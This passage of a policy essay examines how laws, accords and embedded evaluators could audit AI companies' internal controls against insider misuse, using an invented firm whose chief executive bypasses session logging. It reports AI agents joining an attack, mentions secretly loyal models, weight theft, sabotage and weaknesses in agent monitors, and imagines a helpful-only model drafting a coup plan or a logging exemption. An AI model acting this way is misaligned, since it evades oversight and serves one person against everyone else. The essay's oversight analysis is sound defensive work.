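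SB 53's whistleblower protections may be its most useful provision against a company's own leaders. Large developers must give staff who work on catastrophic risks an anonymous way to report dangers, and must pass the reports to the company's officers and directors. They don't have to show a report to an officer or director who is accused in it. At the invented company, an administrator whom the executive told to switch off a log might therefore be able to report the order through this channel, if the danger was serious enough for the law to cover.

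A company that breaks its own framework can face a fine of up to $1 million per violation, although *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A company with revenue of $20 billion a year earns $1 million in about 26 minutes, so the publicity would probably hurt more than the fine. California is willing to go to court, however. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that its attorney general cited 80 incidents as evidence of a "loss of control". The allegations concern OpenAI's AI agents and its safety culture, and ITPro mentions no misuse by staff.

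New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has substantially the same text on these points as SB 53. A second state will therefore receive similar documents, but the act does not require anyone to test the claims in them.

Illinois went further with SB 315 in 2026. From 2028, large developers will have to hire a third party every year to independently audit their compliance with the law's section on frameworks. This is the strongest audit duty in any of these laws, but each company writes the framework that the auditor will use.

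Suppose the invented company promises in its framework that only cleared staff can use its helpful-only models and that a log records every session. The auditor would have to test both promises, and the executive's standing exemption would violate them. If the company promised only "appropriate measures against insider risk", the auditor could pass it after checking only a phishing course. PwC's assessments of Facebook had the same weakness, because Facebook's managers had written the criteria.

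The Illinois audit could even encourage vaguer frameworks, since a company that expects an auditor in 2028 has a reason to remove any promise it might break. California limits this somewhat by requiring a company that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and justify the change, so journalists and regulators could notice if a promise about logging had been removed. Illinois could address the problem better by requiring every framework to include a few specific controls, such as a complete list of accounts exempt from logging.

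Two California bills introduced in 2025 dealt more with who audits AI companies than with what the auditors examine. AB 1405 would set up a state register of AI auditors and a way for the public to report auditors' misconduct, but it would not require any company to hire one. SB 813, as first drafted, would let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI companies, and certified companies would gain some protection from lawsuits. A certifying body could choose to test executives' accounts. But certification would be voluntary, so a company with something to hide could avoid it or look for a less demanding certifier.

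The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is more explicit about insiders. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed, while Meta refused. An appendix that Delaney and colleagues quote commits signatories to guard against insiders, including models that steal their own weights or carry out sabotage. Signatories also have to describe all their security measures to the European AI Office, which can demand further documents under the AI Act.

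However, the code's main provision on outside evaluators, which Charnock and colleagues quote, requires them to conduct model evaluations. They would study what a model can do and might never ask who can use it. It is also unsettled whether the AI Act itself applies to a company's internal use of a model, although the code's definition of "use" includes use by the signatory. The AI Office could ask the invented company for its list of exempt accounts but is not obliged to. Background checks, a common defence against insider threats, would reveal little about a chief executive who founded the company.

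### What company frameworks promise

An audit of a company's compliance with its own framework can only be as demanding as that framework. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues, of the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%, and Cohere had the lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

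Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero. Yet a company that copied the best existing written commitment on each point of governance would have scored 75%, compared with a median of 20%.

Stelling and colleagues scored documents, and a company may do more or less than its framework promises. They also looked more at whether a commitment was present than at how good it was. An Illinois auditor, though, would find it hard to enforce a good practice that the framework doesn't mention.

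The commitments on outside evaluation leave companies a lot of discretion. Anthropic's February 2026 policy provides for external parties to evaluate capabilities and alignment "as appropriate", and Google DeepMind's 2026 framework uses the same phrase for external evaluations. OpenAI's 2025 framework promises independent evaluations "when available and feasible". Charnock and colleagues quote all three commitments, which concern evaluations of models. An auditor could hardly find that a company had broken a promise to act "as appropriate", because the company decides what is appropriate.

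Companies sometimes exceed these promises. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions several METR reviews of the company's risk reports over the previous year. In one of its reports, Anthropic admitted that its security standard did not cover sophisticated insiders, which gave an outside reviewer at least a written statement to challenge. But reading a report still doesn't show a reviewer whose account bypasses a log.

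### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an independent external auditor or evaluator checks the monitoring again, and an independent committee of the board oversees the reports.

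This is close to how financial auditing works, but the accord, which Trump called "morally binding", has no legal force. National Law Review points out that it contains no penalties and no rules on who qualifies as an auditor, what makes one independent, how to test the controls or whether to publish the results. The accord leaves open the possibility of turning these steps into law later. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) adds that a new federal task force on AI has 120 days, until around the start of February 2027, to report on risks and opportunities.

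Firms that sell audits have criticised these gaps. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) asks who will audit the AI auditors. *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a practitioner's commentary published by Federal News Network, argues that rules would also stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Both authors have a commercial interest in the subject, and Schellman provides the kind of assurance Desai discusses. But low-cost SOC 2 firms have already shown how price competition can damage audits.

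On 3 December, officials met the companies and announced dates, which CNA (2026) lists:

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety; announce a process for putting in place internal controls on models' alignment |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for controls; aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

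CNA's report of the announcement doesn't name an auditor. OpenAI and Anthropic have each mentioned the accord when announcing outside evaluators. The accord accepts an "auditor or evaluator", so they may consider that part done. An evaluator's report can be valuable, but it is an attestation only if the evaluator reaches a conclusion based on stated criteria.

Attestation is harder because the companies are due to hire auditors a month before they have minimum standards for the controls. An auditor who starts on 31 December could help improve those standards or, less usefully, agree to test whatever the company writes in January.

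The accord's stated subject is how models behave, including whether they hack systems in unintended ways. At the invented company, a helpful-only model that planned a cyberattack for the chief executive would be doing what its user asked. Monitoring for misaligned models might miss this, because the danger comes from the executive. A secret loyalty fits the accord better, since a model that covertly serves one person is misaligned with everyone else. The accord therefore gives an auditor some reason to check whether a model is secretly loyal to the executive, but little reason to look for the executive's unlogged sessions.

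The board committee could fill that gap, because the accord doesn't stop companies from auditing more than their models. But it doesn't specify what makes a committee independent, and at Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of shareholder votes.

### Two early embedded assessments

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work inside a company with access similar to employees'. Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation GovAI, think this can reveal things that remote testing can't. Evaluators can compare what the company tells them with what they see, and ask for more evidence when the two don't match.

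METR carried out the first embedded assessment at Anthropic in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents and found several weaknesses the company hadn't known about.

The second assessment followed the Hugging Face incident. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices in July and August studying how the company's agents had behaved. METR reported that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The investigators asked how OpenAI had assembled the data it gave them, and requested a fuller set of transcripts to fill gaps.

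The investigators could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they had to leave substantial parts of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. They also depended on OpenAI's selection of records, so their findings were better evidence of how the agents under investigation behaved in those records than of whether the records were complete.

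Both assessments examined AI agents, and neither was designed to check which employees could use a helpful-only model or whether an executive's account bypassed a log.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have set up since

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators regardless of what its rivals did. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" at his company too.

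Anthropic first named Accenture, a consulting firm, as an embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work and that the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic's business, but it still has a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

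Anthropic's arrangement with METR, announced on 15 October, is stronger. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, a summary of a TechCrunch report, says that the six have company laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic has given up the right to block METR's publications and can request redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly what kind of material it removed and whether it agreed.

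Anthropic's terms differ between outside evaluators. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, does narrower reviews and needs the company's permission to publish. Evaluators in a middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Only METR has the highest level of access. Anyone told that Anthropic "has independent evaluators" needs to know which of these terms apply.

Six people may also be too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs notes that large banks, which Anthropic uses as a comparison, have whole teams of resident examiners. He expects the six to spend most of their capacity keeping up with internal documents. His estimate is an outsider's guess, but it is a good reason to set priorities in advance.

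OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, with four organisations:

| Assessor | Work at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months, studying whether models try to undermine their developers' control and whether anyone would notice |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run, and a planned second test of its monitoring |
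| Transluce | Six weeks on site, reviewing how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception |
| Goodfire | Analysis of models' internal workings during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) both describe work on models. Apollo Research considers it essential that it has the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, particular models and set periods. OpenAI can withhold information because of technical difficulty, security or trade secrets, but it has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable.

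Apollo Research faces much stricter rules on talking to employees at OpenAI than METR does at Anthropic. OpenAI selects the employees whom Apollo Research may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In the same report, Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, says that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, that no standards yet exist for such work, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

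In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's September promise. He cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He thinks Goodfire's work looks much like a contractor's. Help with debugging may make OpenAI's models safer, but it isn't independent scrutiny.

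The conversation rules would matter a great deal if an assessment examined the company's leaders. Suppose the invented company adopted Apollo Research's terms, and an engineer who wasn't on the approved list wanted to tell an assessor about the executive's exemption. The assessor would have to involve the company before hearing the details, so the company could identify the engineer. Apollo Research, as quoted by Mowshowitz, also can't publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. It can, however, reveal that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Readers of a report on the invented company might therefore learn that it had declined to confirm a statement, but not that the statement was about an executive.

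Under METR's terms at Anthropic, the engineer could speak more freely, and the exemption would not obviously fit any redaction category that UA.News lists. A company could still try to redact it, for instance by having its lawyers investigate first and then claiming legal privilege, but METR could object publicly.

### What would have to change to examine executives

GovAI's recommendations contain the most detailed design so far for embedded assessments. Charnock and colleagues recommend that the assessments run continuously and cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, the agents' permissions, and the alignment of models. Evaluators would publish detailed reports at least quarterly, including recommendations that the company had not yet addressed. The company would then publish a response plan and report on its progress. Serious incidents would trigger extra investigations. Evaluators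 could use the same design to examine executives, but several parts would need to change.

An assessment of internal access controls would have to cover people's accounts. Evaluators of an AI agent usually look at what it did and which systems it could reach. To examine an executive's access, they would also need the permissions on human accounts, the settings of the access software and the history of changes to both. Charnock and colleagues already suggest extending embedded assessments to the security of model weights, which would give evaluators some of these records.

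Charnock and colleagues propose giving evaluators the same access as the company's own risk assessors or its senior alignment researchers. At the invented company, neither group can see the executive's permissions. For "employee-like access" to include those permissions, evaluators would need to read whatever the access administrators can read, without being able to change it.

They would also need to be able to talk to any employee in private. Charnock and colleagues observe that staff may tell on-site reviewers things in informal conversation that they haven't told management. They discuss this as a risk to the company's secrets, but it would be one of the method's main advantages in an examination of management.

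Under GovAI's design, a senior employee in charge of safety first reviews the findings, and serious concerns go to the board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. That is sensible for a fault in an agent's permissions. But if a finding concerns the chief executive, the evaluators should take it straight to the oversight body, because the senior employee probably reports to the chief executive. They should also be able to go to a regulator if the oversight body does nothing. Charnock and colleagues want a government body to receive serious concerns that a company has failed to resolve, but they treat this as a later step.

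The executives would also have to lose the power to end the assessment quietly. Both companies host evaluators voluntarily, so a chief executive who feared a finding could let the contract lapse and blame the cost or a lack of office space. As with covert tests, the contract should let the evaluators disclose that the assessment ended early and describe what they had been examining.

Companies may object that evaluators who investigate their hosts will not be invited back, and that the public would then know less about AI agents than it does now. This is a real risk as long as no law requires embedded assessments. Companies would find a modest extension of the existing work less threatening than a separate investigation of their leadership.

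GovAI already wants evaluators to check whether monitoring covers all the agent activity that matters, which requires finding out whose activity is excluded. At Anthropic, that would include employees who had opted out of its AI supervisor. An evaluator could ask for a list of every excluded account and report how many belong to executives or people who work directly for them. At the invented company, a complete list would include the standing exemption, even though nobody had set out to examine an executive.

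## Whether an imperfect attestation is worth having

A sufficiently determined chief executive could get round most of the checks described so far. An attestation might still be worth its cost if it stops people who are less determined. The argument goes like this:

1. Many people who might misuse a model are opportunists, who would do it if it were easy but won't work hard to make it possible.
2. An audit increases the number of people who have to help an insider or keep quiet.
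3. Once an auditor has reported on a control, removing it is visible and needs a reason.
4. So an attestation that misses determined misuse still prevents some of the rest.

A critic can accept all four steps and still object that a clean report does harm because people trust it too much.

### Are many misusers opportunists?

Davidson and colleagues imagine a case in which restricting access could prevent a coup that nobody was planning. A leader asks a superintelligent helpful-only model how to achieve some goal. The model replies that seizing power would work best and supplies a plan that lets the leader plausibly deny wrongdoing. Without access to the model, the leader might never have considered a coup. This hypothetical case shows why a control might matter even if the leader could have removed it with some effort.

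Hospitals provide evidence about less serious misuse. Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022), in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access*, studied 444 employees of a large medical centre whom its monitoring system had caught opening patients' records without permission. The centre emailed 219 of them that night to say that it had identified the access and that this was a privacy violation. Of those, 4 (2%) did it again during the seven-month trial, compared with 90 of the 225 (40%) who got no email. The warning alone seems to explain the gap, because the centre disciplined nobody until the trial ended.

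The study is labelled nonrandomised, although it describes choosing the recipients at random, and one author worked for Protenus, which sells this kind of monitoring. Almost all the repeat violations involved the same patient as the first violation, which suggests curiosity about a particular person more than a plan to steal data. An executive who wants help with a cyberattack may be harder to discourage. The warning also depended on a log, so the executive with the standing exemption at the invented company would never get the email.

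### Audits of Indonesian village roads

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) gives better evidence on whether the prospect of an audit changes behaviour. It reports a randomised experiment in 608 villages on Java, each of which had received a grant, typically about $8,800, mostly to surface a dirt road. Before building started, Olken told a random selection of the villages that the government's audit agency would definitely audit their project. The usual chance of an audit was about 4%.

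To measure theft, Olken's engineers dug samples out of the finished roads, and his surveyors checked local prices and wages. He then compared the estimated cost of each road with what the village claimed to have spent. The missing share of spending was 27.7% in villages without the promised audit and 19.2% in villages with it, a reduction of about 30%. In one version of the analysis, the reduction was only 4.8 percentage points, which could plausibly be due to chance, but in most versions it was around eight points.

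The threat of an audit seems to have mattered more than anything the auditors did on site. Missing spending was about the same whether auditors came both during and after construction or only afterwards. The auditors found something wrong in 90% of villages, but mostly poor paperwork, such as an incomplete ledger, and seldom proof of a crime. They read their findings aloud at an open village meeting, so officials had reason to fear embarrassment even if prosecution was unlikely.

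Theft fell at every level of the distribution, so the audits deterred large thefts as well as small ones. But about a fifth of the money still went missing in villages that were certain to face an audit. The effect was strongest where the village head faced re-election within two years. Missing spending fell to about 6% in those villages, but a founder who controls the board of an AI company faces no such election.

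Olken's result and the Gujarat experiment, in which plants polluted less once their auditors had reason to be honest, both support the case for attestation. But neither shows how much an AI company's executives would change their behaviour. Olken could dig up a road to measure what was missing, but nobody has an independent measure of how often insiders misuse AI models, so a company might never know if an attestation cut misuse by 30%.

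Audits of internal controls are closer to the proposed attestation, but the evidence on them is about disclosure. Rice and Weber found that most companies with weak controls had reported them as effective. This does not show whether the prospect of an audit had led other companies to fix their controls.

### Counting the people who must keep quiet

Without an audit, the executive at the invented company needs only one engineer to write the exemption and say nothing. Suppose an auditor asks for a list of every exempt account and an explanation of the 300 sessions missing from the log. The administrator who prepares the list has to leave out the executive's account, another engineer has to invent an explanation for the missing sessions, and the head of security has to sign a statement that the list is complete. If all three know the truth, the executive now needs four people to keep quiet instead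 of one.

Suppose each person has a 10% chance of exposing the exemption in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* people exposes it that year is 1 − 0.9^*n*, which is 10% for one person and 34% for four.

The independence assumption is doubtful because these people work together, may own shares in the company and may admire the executive. Suppose instead that in 80% of such companies the executive's circle is so loyal that nobody would ever talk, while in the other 20% each person has a 50% chance of talking. The average person still has a 10% chance, but adding people now helps much less:

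| People who must keep quiet | Chance of exposure if they decide independently | Chance of exposure if loyalty is shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 15% |
| 4 | 34% | 19% |
| 8 | 57% | 20% |

With shared loyalty, the chance cannot exceed 20%, however many people the executive has to involve. FTX is a warning because, according to regulators, several engineers knew about Alameda's exemptions, which lasted more than three years.

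The executive may also be able to choose the accomplices. If all four are friends with only a 2% chance each of talking, the chance of exposure is about 8%, even if they decide independently. If the auditor's procedures replace one friend with an outsider who has a 30% chance of talking, the chance of exposure rises to 34%. So an auditor should try to get evidence from people the executive didn't choose, such as staff at the identity provider. Requiring a second person to review code is less useful if the executive can pick the reviewer. Davidson and colleagues accept that two people could conspire to write and approve the code for a secret loyalty.

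A head of security who has been deceived into believing that the list is complete is not an accomplice, so their signature adds nobody who could expose the exemption. An attestation therefore has to require signatories to check the facts themselves.

### Removing a control in public view

If this year's report on the invented company describes a log of every session and next year's doesn't, a reader can ask what changed. People inside the company may also resist the change. Davidson and colleagues argue that removing transparency measures would hurt other powerful people, who could form a coalition to keep those measures. Davidson and colleagues add that a leader will find it harder to justify removing a safeguard that barely slows anyone down. A company that wants to keep its logging should therefore make it fast, so that no executive can plausibly blame it for delaying research.

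This protection is much stronger against abolishing a control than against bypassing it. Someone could order the log switched off for an afternoon, or exempt one account, without changing the published description. If a company let the attestation lapse, readers would notice that no new report had arrived, but they couldn't tell whether the company was saving money or hiding something.

### The harm a clean report can do

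PwC's clean opinion on Facebook's privacy controls in 2017 shows how a report can reassure people without protecting them. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing frontier AI could turn into a checkbox exercise. They support auditing as a supplement to regulation and internal safety work, but regulators and customers may treat it as a replacement because relying on a finished report is easier than demanding something better.

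Suppose a government department plans to demand its own direct feed of the invented company's access records. Assume, for illustration, that the feed would prevent 60% of misuse and an attestation would prevent 30%, roughly the reduction in Olken's villages. Out of every 100 cases that would occur with neither check, 40 would remain with the feed alone, 70 with the attestation alone, and 28 with both, if they work independently. But a clean report might persuade the department to drop its plan. If the chance of that were more than about 29%, the attestation would increase misuse on average.

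An attestation can't displace a stronger check that nobody was going to demand. That is close to the situation at the end of 2026, when no law in force clearly requires any outside audit of these controls. The greater danger is that companies could cite clean reports as proof that new laws are unnecessary. An attestation is probably worth having at a company that faces no stronger outside check, provided that the report prominently lists what the auditor did not test. A government that can get direct access to the records should not accept an attestation instead.

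Insiders can also learn from an audit what nobody checks. Olken's auditors looked at accounts and roads but not at who got the jobs. In audited villages, relatives of the project head were 14 percentage points more likely to work on the project, compared with an overall average of 30% of households. Olken thinks officials may have replaced one form of corruption with another, though he doesn't consider this proven. *The Deterrence Effects of Tax Whistleblower Laws*, a study of New York, found a similar change among companies that could relocate most cheaply. They cut their number of establishments in the state but did not reduce their tax avoidance.

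An executive who knows that auditors test only the official helpful-only model could have someone fine-tune another copy. The auditor can make this harder by checking every way to access a model and varying the tests each year. The company would still learn something about the audit from each visit, because the auditor has to ask for records.

Audits also take security staff's time. If two of the invented company's ten log reviewers spent three months preparing evidence, the team would lose 5% of its reviewing time that year. That is tolerable if the evidence improves the reviews, but wasteful if the two reviewers spend the three months taking screenshots of settings nobody doubts.

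### Whistleblowers

Employees' tips expose far more fraud than outside auditors do, so an attestation might do more good by encouraging people to speak up than by finding misuse directly. Studies of whistleblowing suggest that money and protection both affect whether people do.

The False Claims Act, a US law, pays people who expose fraud against the government. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) found that when court decisions increased these rewards, people filed more lawsuits, and a larger share of the suits ended in settlements. If the extra cases had been mostly frivolous, that share would probably have fallen. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2007) also found that rewards affected detection without increasing frivolous suits. But the long-term income of whistleblowers in the 2021 study fell by about 8.6%, or $6,500 a year. An engineer at a frontier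 AI company, where pay is much higher, could lose far more.

Rewards may also deter misconduct. Since 2011 the SEC has paid whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in successful cases with sanctions above $1 million. Berger and Lee (2022), in *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, estimate that the programme reduced the probability of fraud by 12% to 22% at newly exposed companies, compared with companies already subject to similar state laws. They measured fraud with a score meant to predict accounting manipulation, not by counting actual frauds. They think managers probably tightened internal controls to find problems before a whistleblower reported them. If so, rewards could give an AI company's managers a reason to want a thorough audit.

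Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2022) found that laws against retaliatory firing improved workplace safety only where employers faced strong enough penalties for breaking them. It also helps if employees lose less money when they are fired. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) found that workers filed more safety complaints when unemployment benefits rose, and that regulators then found more violations. The effect was concentrated at companies with weaker internal controls, monitoring and employee relations, which is also where an outside auditor would most need witnesses.

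*The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025) notes that employees often don't know about regulators' reporting programmes or doubt that regulators will investigate. An auditor can help with both problems by interviewing staff in private, asking directly about exemptions and telling them where else they can report.

Management should not decide whom the auditor meets. In another part of Olken's experiment, villagers received anonymous forms for commenting on the road project. The forms reduced missing spending only when schools distributed them. When neighbourhood heads did so, they seem to have given the forms mostly to people who already supported the project. OpenAI's power to choose which employees may speak to Apollo Research creates a similar risk.

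A published attestation also gives employees a specific claim to check. An engineer who notices a line in the access software that exempts an account from logging might assume that somebody approved it. If the company then publishes a report stating that no account is exempt, the engineer knows that the statement is false and can point to the line. For this to work, the report would have to describe the controls in enough detail for staff to recognise an error, and the auditor would have to accept corrections after publication.

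Neither private interviews nor a published claim helps much when very few people know about an exemption. If only one engineer at the invented company knows about the exemption, an auditor who interviews 50 of the 2,000 staff at random has a 2.5% chance of meeting that engineer. If the auditor instead interviewed all 12 people who maintain the access software, the engineer would be among them, but the executive could easily guess who had talked. The auditor can protect the engineer by using the interview only as a lead, then finding the exemption independently in the settings and citing the settings in the report.

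The executive might not need an engineer to write the exemption. Davidson and colleagues want companies to train AI systems to refuse to help anyone circumvent security, but a helpful-only model, which lacks that training, would probably write it on request. If the executive can also install it without another person's approval, the auditor has no accomplice to interview and there is no potential whistleblower. The company should require a named person outside the executive's control to approve every change to the access software, and the auditor should test whether the software accepts a change without that approval.
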